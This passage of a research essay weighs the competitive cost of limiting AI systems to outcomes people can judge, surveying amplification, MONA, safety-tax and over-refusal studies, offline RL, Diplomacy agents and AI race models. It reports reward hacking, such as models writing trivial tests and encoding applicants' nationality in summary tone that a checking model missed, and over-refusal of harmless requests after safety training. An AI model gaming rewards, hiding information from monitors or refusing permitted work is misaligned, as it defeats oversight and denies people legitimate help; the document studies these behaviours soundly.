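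Christiano described much the same difficulty a year earlier in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse in such cases, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

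A developer would lose very little by refusing one accelerator, but it would lose more each year by refusing every design that nobody understands, as a growing share of the best designs became ones nobody understands. In the same interview, Christiano doubts that the first developers of powerful AI will have enough of a lead to be picky about how they use it, because the world will probably already be full of AI systems that are almost as good. He also thinks that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because people want nicer things next year and would use the AI as soon as it was practical. So a restricted developer's customers may be impatient even if it has no rivals.

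People can sometimes safely accept an argument they don't understand. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read. But an argument for an accelerator also depends on claims about the physical world, some of which people may be unable to test without building the machine.

Christiano hopes to make the reviewers smarter. In his method, iterative amplification, a human trains a weak AI and, once it is useful, uses several copies of it as assistants to better judge the next, stronger version, and so on. Each version is supposed to stay aligned while the overseer stays ahead of the system in training. If this worked, review would be faster and would reject fewer good plans, so a restricted developer would lose less to its rivals. But by the end, the human would be doing very little of the judging. The limit would then depend on the AI assistants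 sharing people's sense of what is familiar, and a mistake at an early stage could carry over into all the later ones.

### When every option is new

Limiting results puts a developer at little disadvantage only if much of the new technology that AI invents leads to outcomes people already know how to judge. One commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, which is a reason to doubt that this condition holds. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, makes the related point in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a penalty keeping an AI close to its past experience would also keep it from having novel ideas.

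Steiner wouldn't trust anyone's judgment, including Steiner's own, in a situation chosen specifically to make that judgment go wrong, and the commenter agreed that such cases are very problematic. Most new technology isn't chosen that way, so a limit that ruled out only these cases would be much less of a handicap than one that treated everything new as suspect. But it would be harder to write, because an AI searching for the most profitable plan could end up in such a situation without anybody intending it.

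Much also depends on how far ahead the system looks. The refrigerator was a new machine, but people could easily judge its main result, which was that food kept longer. Social media's first result, that people could send messages to their friends, was also easy to judge, but it later affected politics and teenagers in ways that people still argue about. Nearly every invention will pass if a restricted system considers only the first year, but almost none will if it considers the next fifty. A developer that insists on such a long view may have little to sell.

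The developer could also make an unfamiliar outcome familiar by trying it on a small scale. It might give the pain implant to 50 volunteers and let ethicists and the public argue about the tissue for a couple of years. This delays the product rather than ruling it out, but it doesn't help much if the strange effects appear only when millions of people use the product.

A developer that restricts its system alone faces another difficulty, because its rivals keep changing the world. Once they are selling strange products to everybody, every option open to the restricted system, including doing nothing, leads to a world that people don't know how to judge. Under a strict limit, the system would have to refuse every request. The developer could instead rule out only the unfamiliar changes that its own system would add. That would make the system usable again, but the limit would gradually stop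 serving its purpose. After a rival had made the pain implant common, one more seller would change very little, so the restricted company could start selling it too. If it always followed its rival in this way, its only loss would come from the delay, and the world would become just as strange as it would have without the limit.

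## How large is the gap in systems that have been tested?

Nobody has yet run an experiment that compares a system restricted to familiar outcomes with an otherwise identical unrestricted one. Researchers have tested related limits on which plans a system can learn, how far it can stray from human behavior, and which requests it will answer. Some of these limits made the system much worse, while others made almost no difference or improved it.

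### Rewarding only the steps an overseer endorses

The test closest to conservative planning comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the expected sum of later rewards. It will learn a strange first step if that step leads to a high reward later. MONA replaces V with A, an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be later on. Each step's training therefore ignores the rewards for later steps. The agent can still follow long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

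In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher reward than the model trained under MONA's limit, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

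In the second experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a second model that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The limit did lower performance in this experiment, but only because the better score required cheating, so a lender that cared only about repayments would have preferred the model that cheated.

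The researchers designed these tasks to contain a cheat, which made them good for studying cheating but less useful for measuring how much performance the limit sacrifices when the strange plan is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss in that case. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A MONA agent would find it hard or impossible to learn such a move because no overseer would have endorsed it. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most cheating in other ways.

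The limit can be more or less strict. The overseer can approve only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out alone, or any step that looks useful, or whatever a research team or a prediction market expects to work. At the loosest setting, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more approval depends on results, the higher the measured reward and the weaker the protection. When they based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the cheating came back. A developer who is losing to rivals could therefore loosen the limit gradually and see a better score each time.

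### Learning Go without human games

Go offers a clearer measurement of what a system can lose by staying close to human behavior. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares it with a network of the same architecture trained to predict the moves of human experts. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was so strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

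A better-known comparison, between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, is harder to interpret. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat Master, an earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Master had started from human games, but it then improved by playing against itself and was not restricted to human moves. It also relied on hand-designed features and quick simulated games that AlphaGo Zero did without, so human data may explain only part of the difference. Master had itself beaten the best professionals 60–0. Starting from human play therefore seems to have been a modest handicap at most, compared with the severe handicap of being confined to imitation.

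Go is close to the worst case for a limit of this kind, because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a program can try a bizarre move thousands of times without hurting anybody. A drug company can't test a product by launching it 29 million times. The result also applies only to a limit on means or on distance from human behavior, since a won game is a familiar outcome.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

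Most measurements of the alignment tax concern language models that refuse harmful requests. Recent ones focus on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. In one version, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from a dataset called SafeChain and contained long chains of thought. The researchers then tested the model on three mathematics and science tests and 1,000 new harmful questions.

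| Model | Average accuracy on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at the tests than before it learned to reason. The longer examples did less damage to its test scores but prevented fewer harmful answers. With the long chains of thought, one of two other models lost only 1 percentage point on the science test, and its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The other lost 8 points, and its harmful answers didn't fall. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway.

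Later methods greatly reduced the loss. Some build better examples, and others freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that even the improved methods of the time left a slight loss.

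In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought the loss in test scores close to zero. Their method trains the model on safety and reasoning problems together. When an update that would improve safety conflicts with one that would improve reasoning, the method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For example, if moving up improves reasoning and the best step for safety is 3 to the right and 2 down, the method moves only 3 to the right. The average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for a model twice that size. Average safety scores rose from 44% to 93% for the smaller model and from 66% to 94% for the larger one.

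However, some of the loss appeared in refusals of harmless requests, which the tests didn't measure. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After safety training, it refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The version that averaged 64.8% appears, from its safety scores, to be the one that refused 47.7%. These requests are deliberately confusing, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

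Restricting a system to familiar outcomes would probably hurt its competitiveness more through refusals than through lower test scores. A mathematics test doesn't measure how often a system refuses work, but customers who are refused can go to a competitor. Unfamiliar outcomes are also likely to be harder to recognize than harmful requests. Developers can collect thousands of examples of requests that people largely agree are harmful, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, but they would have far fewer examples of outcomes that nobody knows how to judge. A system that can't reliably identify unfamiliar outcomes will either refuse too much or let too much through.

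### A formal definition of the alignment tax

Researchers usually calculate the tax by subtracting one test score from another, but *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines it geometrically. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability, such as coding, to another. Safety training moves the points by at most a distance B.

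The alignment tax rate τ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. It is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that space and ranges from 0 to 1. With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ = cos²α. If the two are perpendicular, τ is 0 and developers can improve safety without affecting the capability.

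In general, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At a tax rate of 0.25, developers can get 87% of the maximum gain for free, and even at 0.81 they can get 44%. The remainder can be expensive. For one capability, the best safety gain S that is possible with a capability change C is

S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

Suppose B is 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, so that the two directions partly oppose each other. Safety can increase by 0.87 without lowering capability, but raising it from 0.87 to the maximum of 1 lowers capability by 0.5. Developers who stop slightly short of the maximum lose far less capability.

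At 60 degrees, τ is also 0.25, but the step that improves safety the most raises capability by 0.5. Because τ is a square, it doesn't show whether the two directions help or hinder each other. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but this is true only if the directions are opposed. If they coincide, safety and capability improve together. Young recognizes a version of this favorable case and calls it a negative tax.

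Young also predicts that only part of the tax shrinks as models grow. That part arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so they overlap by accident. On average, 40 unrelated capabilities in a space with 4,000 dimensions add about 40/4,000, or 0.01, to the tax rate. The rest of the tax comes from related skills. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require understanding what the reader believes, so a larger model won't separate them. Developers could tell the two parts apart by measuring the tax on models of increasing size and checking whether it keeps falling.

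No experiment has tested the theory directly. It assumes that models represent concepts as linear directions and that training changes the model only slightly. It also takes the safety direction as given, but for a restricted system the hard part is finding a direction that corresponds to "leads to an outcome people can judge". Even with that direction, the developer could face a tax rate of zero and still lose sales, because the rate measures lost ability and not the jobs that the system turns down.

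### Why a limit can help

A rival with more options should do at least as well as a restricted system, but only if it can tell which options are good. Suppose a firm's AI scores 100 unfamiliar plans that are equally good, and each score has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or $25 million, too high. The firm will pick that plan expecting an extra $25 million and make nothing extra. If a more powerful AI scores 10,000 such plans, the firm will expect an extra $39 million and still make nothing extra.

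Plans differ in quality, so searching through them usually finds one that is better than average. Suppose the firm also has a familiar plan that will certainly make $10 million more than the average unfamiliar one. The table compares it with the top-scoring of 100 unfamiliar plans, under different assumptions about how much the unfamiliar plans' true profits vary and how large the errors in their scores are. Both are standard deviations in millions of dollars.

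| Real differences between plans | Errors in the scores | Gain the top plan promises | Gain it delivers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | Familiar plan |
| 5 | 10 | 28 | 6 | Familiar plan |
| 5 | 2 | 13 | 12 | Unfamiliar plan |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 18 | Unfamiliar plan |

In the second row, a firm restricted to the familiar plan makes $4 million more than a rival that trusts its scores. In the third row, the plans are equally varied but the scores are more accurate, and the restricted firm makes $2 million less than its rival.

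A rival that knows how large its errors usually are can avoid the trap by discounting its top score and taking the familiar plan whenever that is the better bet. On average, such a rival never does worse than the restricted firm. So the limit helps only when a system lacks a reliable estimate of its own errors, which is often the case for plans unlike any that people have tried. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a similar point about machine learning in general. Developers add penalties that steer a model toward simple or robust solutions because data and computing power are limited, and they wouldn't need to if both were unlimited.

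### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out, often has this problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 5,000 patients who took a low or medium dose of a drug, plus three who took a very high dose and happened to recover quickly. A system that estimates the value of each dose and picks the best will prescribe the very high one. If it could experiment, the results would soon expose the mistake. The errors can also build up over a long treatment, because the system's estimate for today's dose depends partly on its estimate for tomorrow's best dose, and that estimate may also be too high.

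Conservative methods lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records or penalize the system for choosing them. Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced a widely used one, conservative Q-learning, in 2020. On simulated control tasks and video games, it often scored two to five times as high as earlier offline methods. Many of those methods already discouraged unusual actions, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of discouraging them. But the adoption of conservative methods is good evidence that a system learning only from records tends to do better if it stays close to them.

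The benefit lasts only while no new data are added to the record. If the very high dose is the best one, the conservative system will miss it, and a rival hospital that runs a proper trial will find it. These methods limit how far a system departs from recorded actions, whatever the outcome, so they are closer to conservative planning than to a limit on unfamiliar outcomes.

### Playing with people

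In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and winning without cooperating is very difficult. In the version without conversation, players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained agents to win this version while staying close to human play (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022).

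The researchers first trained a network to imitate people. They then had agents practice against themselves to maximize u − λD, where u is the expected score, D measures how far the agent's choice of moves departs from the imitator's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent with λ = 0 maximizes only the score, and one with a very large λ imitates people.

The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. If all seven players were equally good, each would average about 14% of the points. The two agents that had trained with the penalty averaged 27% and 26%. An agent that had learned only by playing against itself, without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The standard errors were 3 or 4 points, which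 is small enough to separate the two agents trained with the penalty from the one that learned only by playing against itself, but not to show that those two were better than the best humans.

The self-taught agent wasn't generally weak, since the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. With seven players, there are many workable conventions for cooperating, and agents that practice only with one another can settle on ones that people don't use. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to agents inventing their own language, which would almost certainly not be English. Starting from human data wasn't enough to keep an agent close to human conventions. In games among AI agents, one that started that way and then trained without the penalty averaged 15%, while the agents with the penalty averaged 28% and 29%. Three expert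 players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which player was which, and each chose one of the penalized agents as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

But the winning agents' own moves were hardly restricted. After the first turn, each played with a λ of 0.0001, while assuming that the other players' values ranged up to 0.1. The agents seem to have benefited mainly from expecting other players to act as humans do. An unrestricted rival could learn to expect this from the same data, so the tournament is better evidence for the value of understanding humans than for the value of a binding limit on an agent's own moves.

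Self-driving cars raise the same problem outside games. Large-scale self-play has produced robust driving programs, but *SPACeR* (2025) warns that programs that only maximize a reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people. Its method adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human traffic, and the resulting programs were competitive with the best imitation-based ones. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) likewise distinguishes superhuman play from play that works with human partners. But if most other cars were also AI systems, a program that had learned their conventions might do better than one that drove like a person.

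### When is the gap large?

The competitive gap is likely to be large when a rival can easily try unusual plans and reliably tell whether they worked. Software is often like this because a program either passes its tests or fails. But a limit on outcomes would matter less there than a limit on methods, since most working software leads to familiar outcomes. The gap is likely to be small or reversed when a competitor has little data and few chances to try again, as in a war, or when success depends on people who need to predict what the AI will do, as in a negotiation.

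Even in fields with poor data, the gap could grow as rivals gather experience. An unrestricted firm may lose money on its first few strange products, but it learns from each one how far to trust its system's scores. A restricted firm can learn from its rivals' public failures, though it won't see most of their data. The restriction may therefore be a handicap by the tenth year, even if it is profitable in the first.

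The gap also depends heavily on what the feedback measures. In the hospital and Diplomacy examples, the penalty helped the system get more of what it was competing for, whether recoveries or points. A limit on unfamiliar outcomes exists instead because people can't yet say whether those outcomes are good. The company that sells the hypothetical pain implant, for example, will have reliable sales figures within months, even if nobody ever learns whether the implant's brain tissue suffers. A rival can therefore become very good at predicting the profit from unfamiliar products without learning whether they are good, and a restricted firm that declines to sell them gets no commercial benefit from avoiding the bad ones.

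## What do race models and experiments say about restraint by one side?

A restricted firm's losses depend partly on whether its rivals slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take its customers. Economists and AI researchers have studied such reactions with mathematical models of races, and one team has run a race game with human players. In all of this work, the competitor who holds back is slower but less likely to cause a disaster. None of it includes a competitor who avoids only unfamiliar outcomes, so the results apply only partly to firms under that restriction.

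### Taking risks to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

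Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/μ. But with n equally matched teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its project is now ε more likely to fail if it wins, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). The teams settle there, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Once s is below 1, adding teams lowers it further because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to protect the value of its own victory.

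The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capability tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everybody's capability is public, the leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know everybody's capability than when they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against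 four others.

Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose freely, but their equations also show what happens if one team commits to full safety. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and μ and e both equal 1. If both choose freely, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25.

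Suppose one team commits to a safety level of 1. If its rival doesn't find out and stays at 0.5, the committed team wins only one race in eight, and its payoff falls to 0.125. If the rival does find out, it raises its own safety to about 0.82, since it can now win without taking so much risk. The committed team then wins a third of the races, all of them safely, so its payoff rises to 0.33. The chance of disaster falls to 12%. In this version of the race, a team gains from unilateral restraint only if its rival knows about it.

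### A prize and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three AI labs. The race lasts for a "takeoff period", from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers.

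Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. One is competition for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

The other force is the shared risk that a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. Going slower makes a catastrophe less likely because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more powerful model arrives. But a lab that speeds up puts all three at risk and considers only its own potential loss.

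Gan compares how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The danger is measured by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A common rule delays all three labs equally, so their chances of the prize don't change. Under such a rule, the labs lose only a month's interest, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25%. A lab that is racing needs a reduction of

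Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly interest rate, κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. So a racing lab refuses a great many delays that all three would welcome together.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
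|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt. Capability still advances in the model because the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they decide. The number of labs also matters. Two labs would take about 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would devote as much as they could to capability and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance.

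Gan's estimate of how much danger comes from the contest depends on which of two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger that its own research adds, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to make that their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this hard, but can't show how strong it is. The comparison with the common rule also depends on the inputs. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it to about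 4%, and the contest would on average explain 44% of the gap.

For some inputs, the model can't be fitted to labs that spend half of their computing power on capability. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose that share. Each month then carries so much danger that hurrying through greatly reduces exposure, and a lab would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race at full speed. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because interest and the shared danger then push labs past 50% even without a contest. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10%, though these estimates didn't assume a takeoff at full speed.

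### One lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response. The last column below follows from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three slow | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
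| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

The lab that slows to 0.06% reaches the end about 49 months after its rivals. The rivals slow a little because they now have only each other to beat. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction when the same limit binds all three labs. The restrained lab's expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even after counting the reduced danger. If all three labs accept the limit, each one's payoff more than triples, but each could then do even better by breaking it. That is why Gan expects little from voluntary pledges on speed and doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to slow the race.

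A smaller act of restraint might not make the rivals slow down. When all three labs are nearly level, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. Gan assumes the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small change by one lab has no effect on the others. A real lab considering restraint would have to guess whether the prize in its industry was above or below this threshold.

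The labs also go faster when safety improves. If a rule makes each lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety work lowers it to 4%. A restriction that made AI less dangerous might likewise encourage all labs, including the restricted one, to go faster.

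### When rivals slow down too

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more encouraging for a firm that holds back. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in Gan's model, more firms make the race more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, every firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would hit it whether or not it took part.

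Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk, since they spend some of the extra on safety. A summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, concludes that limiting firms' access to computing power does not always help. It adds that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The two-team calculation above gives the same result, provided the rivals believe the commitment.

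Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed as they go. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a danger of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

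Suppose that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 10%, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the danger is the same however far AI is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities:

- If the danger is below 5% a year, the firms race. When both race, each firm's profit grows 5 points a year faster than when both pace themselves, and this outweighs the danger.
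- If the danger is between 5% and 10%, the firms may end up racing or pacing. Both would rather pace together, but a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points of growth a year to avoid a smaller danger.
- If the danger is above 10%, they can't both race forever. The firm in front gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the penalty for holding back alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. The danger in this model depends on the most advanced AI in the world, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down. A lagging firm that slows down just falls further behind.

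Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. If a firm can keep its new models secret for a year, it can race unseen during that time and keep the lead it gains. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. When firms can react to each other, knowing what the other is doing lets each one slow down on condition that the other does. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are instead safer when they know less, but they choose their level of safety once and can't react to what a rival does.

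*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes instead that a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If they see each other's decisions immediately, that is enough for both to stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, they always race to disaster. Faster detection can do harm when the firms trust each other moderately, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

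Other economists disagree about whether competitors wait too little or too long. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second makes developers undervalue the option to wait, even though a catastrophe would hurt all of them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

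### How people play a race game

In all of these models, the competitors work out their best moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They paired 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately. Against a safe opponent it paid 2.4 units, compared with 1 for a safe move, and against an unsafe opponent it paid 2 units, compared with 0.6.

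From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end received 100 units, or each received 50 if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had moved unsafely, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

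Under these rules, a player who holds back alone earns much less. If both players move safely for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the race and gets 110 units, while the other gets 8.6. The unsafe move carries a 10% chance of a setback in the highest-risk group and a lower chance in the others.

Participants often chose the unsafe move, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before analyzing the results, so they could not fit the predictions to the data. They expected people to behave more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

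They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level and had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimate linked a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe play.

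These patterns emerged only after the predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competition on unsafe play from the effect of higher pay. And unsafe play endangered only the player who chose it, whereas the models assume a shared catastrophe. Still, if developers copy each other as the players did, one side's restraint may spread, but so may recklessness. The researchers also simulated populations of players who imitate whoever earns the most. At a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy in their main simulation was to start safely and then copy the opponent.

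### When the limit costs more than time

In the race models, holding back only delays a developer. It can still build the same AI as its rivals, and if it wins, it gets the whole prize. Restricting a system to familiar outcomes needn't slow its developer, but it may permanently rule out some products.

Gan's formula for a lab's payoff gives a different result if the limit delays nothing but makes the restricted lab's business worth 20% less, whether or not it wins the prize. Losing a fifth of every possible payoff doesn't change which speed is best, so the lab still races as fast as its rivals. Unless the limit itself makes AI safer, the chance of catastrophe stays at 75%. With the danger held constant, the 20% loss hurts the lab about as much as arriving eight months late.

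It could lose more than that, since buyers who want the forbidden product might take the rest of their business elsewhere. Sharing knowledge wouldn't remove the disadvantage either. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their findings at once, because nobody can get ahead. But a restricted lab still couldn't sell what its limit forbids.

Rivals also have less reason to follow a restricted firm's example. In these models, rivals slow down because a disaster would ruin them too. But the company selling the hypothetical pain implant still gets paid even if the implant contains brain tissue that suffers. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the danger to its profits may be close to zero, and at that level the firms always race. Rivals would have a selfish reason to hold back only if a strange outcome threatened the whole industry. The public reaction to Armstrong's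 semi-sentient teddy bears could be such a threat if it led the government to ban them and every similar product.

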